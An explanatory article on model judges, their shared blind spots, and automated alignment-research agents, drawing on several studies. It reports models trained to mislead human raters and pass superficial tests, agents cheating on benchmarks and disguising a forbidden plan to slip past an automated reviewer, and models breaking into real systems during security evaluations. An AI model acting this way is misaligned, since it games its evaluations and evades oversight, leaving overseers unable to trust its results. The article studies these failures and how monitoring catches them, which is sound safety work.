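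They didn't repeat the tests with people, and they corrected only one of the three set-ups. In the programming task, the software had shortened about 30% of the problems, which is less serious. The model was rewarded there for passing the two simplest tests, which were chosen to imitate how people check programs, so it could learn to pass a superficial check.

Wen and colleagues defended leaving out the story as realistic, because people often judge work without reading all the sources. That is reasonable for the reward model, but a developer would normally make sure that the model answering a question about a story could read it. Chandna and colleagues accept that training can reward misleading people, and say this has happened in real products trained on users' reactions. They argue that this experiment is weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary RLHF.

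The experiments suggest how to prevent this. Wen and colleagues found that when they rewarded their models for actually being correct, the remaining wrong answers misled people far less. Developers can't reward correctness this way for every task, but they can at least give the judge the same documents that the model being judged has.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes

The most serious objection to model judges is that they may make the same mistakes as the models they judge. Both have probably learned from much of the same text, and one may be a copy of the other. If both have learned the same false claim about a drug, the judge will approve an answer that repeats it.

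A company can add a second judge model from a different developer, but as with a second human reviewer, this helps less if both tend to miss the same cases. If each judge misses 10 of 100 bad answers, and both miss the same six, the company will still miss those six when it uses both judges.

Models with different names can also make the same mistakes. Any project that uses the same public reward model as *Rufus-Air* will inherit that reward model's faults, whichever language model it trains.

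Evidence from outside the models is a stronger safeguard. Running a program shows whether it crashes, regardless of what either model predicted. The passages in Jain and colleagues' experiment may have helped for a similar reason, because the software guaranteed that each quotation appeared on the web page. But the model still chose which passages to show, so a person could see only genuine quotations and still miss important evidence.

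People can also review the cases on which two judges disagree. In the example above, each judge misses four bad answers that the other catches, so a reviewer would see those eight but not the six that both judges approved. To find those six, she also has to read a random sample of the answers on which the judges agreed. As with monitoring, she would need a very large sample to find a rare mistake.

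### What people still have to decide

Some questions don't have an answer that a better judge could discover. A rubric for grading replies to a frightened patient might give points for bluntness about the risks and for kindness. A model can apply the rubric consistently, but somebody has to decide how much each quality counts, and doctors and patients may disagree. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about what people want. They also expect people to write the rules and provide the judgments used to train and test the raters, even if models do all the rating.

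People are also responsible for the result, and a company can't excuse a harmful product by pointing to a high score from its judge model. The people responsible therefore need to be able to inspect samples of the judge's verdicts, overrule them and stop using the judge. This takes much less time than labelling every answer, but it requires people who can recognise a bad verdict.

### Automated alignment researchers

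Several teams have tested how small the human role could become in alignment research, the work of making models behave as people intend. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that corrects safety failures in language models with "minimal human intervention". The following month, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presented agents that study how to train a strong model using only a weaker one's supervision.

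A larger test came in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents the job of correcting a fault in a small open model. The ten faults included sycophancy, deception and revealing private information. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained the model for about 30 minutes. They then used the score to plan their next attempt.

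People chose the faults, selected and checked the benchmarks, and wrote the rules. For each fault, three to five benchmarks measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed. The researchers combined these results with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third scored zero, while one that closed half the gap on all three scored 50%. They disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities. They also kept one benchmark secret to test whether the improvement was real.

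On all ten faults, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. 28 safety researchers, who had each published on at least one of these faults, also spent up to eight hours developing an idea. The agents beat the researchers' best method on all seven faults for which the researchers proposed ideas, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

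The agents had an advantage in this comparison because they could learn from each result, while people submitted an idea and never got to improve it. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. In its summary, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the people 20%, but the 20% is an average across the human ideas. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

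People's ideas didn't help the agents much either. The researchers started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two sets did about equally well. But all of the agents had read the same published research, so they still relied on a great deal of human work.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of these became the method the researchers reported. But the monitor, like the agents, was Claude Opus 4.8, so it could have missed the same kinds of cheating that the agents failed to recognise. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents' written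 reasoning tended to reveal it, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in about 60 hours, using around 2,400 training examples. The version that Anthropic released closed 72%. Both figures come from Petri, an automated tool that tests a model in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Similar Petri scores don't mean that the two versions are similarly safe. After its models broke into real systems during security evaluations, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits hadn't revealed misalignment that severe.

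The study reduced the amount of human work much more than its importance. When the agents worked on a single benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests, so the results depended heavily on people choosing several good benchmarks. People, who can make mistakes, also decided what the benchmarks should measure, although the study's blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describes the judge as "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human".

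Much alignment research has no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such work could look convincing while containing errors that neither the agents nor the people checking them notice. Developers would then be confident that an unsafe model was safe. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to this kind of research. They also point out that agents have nothing to improve against if a fault is too new or rare for anyone to have built a test for it.
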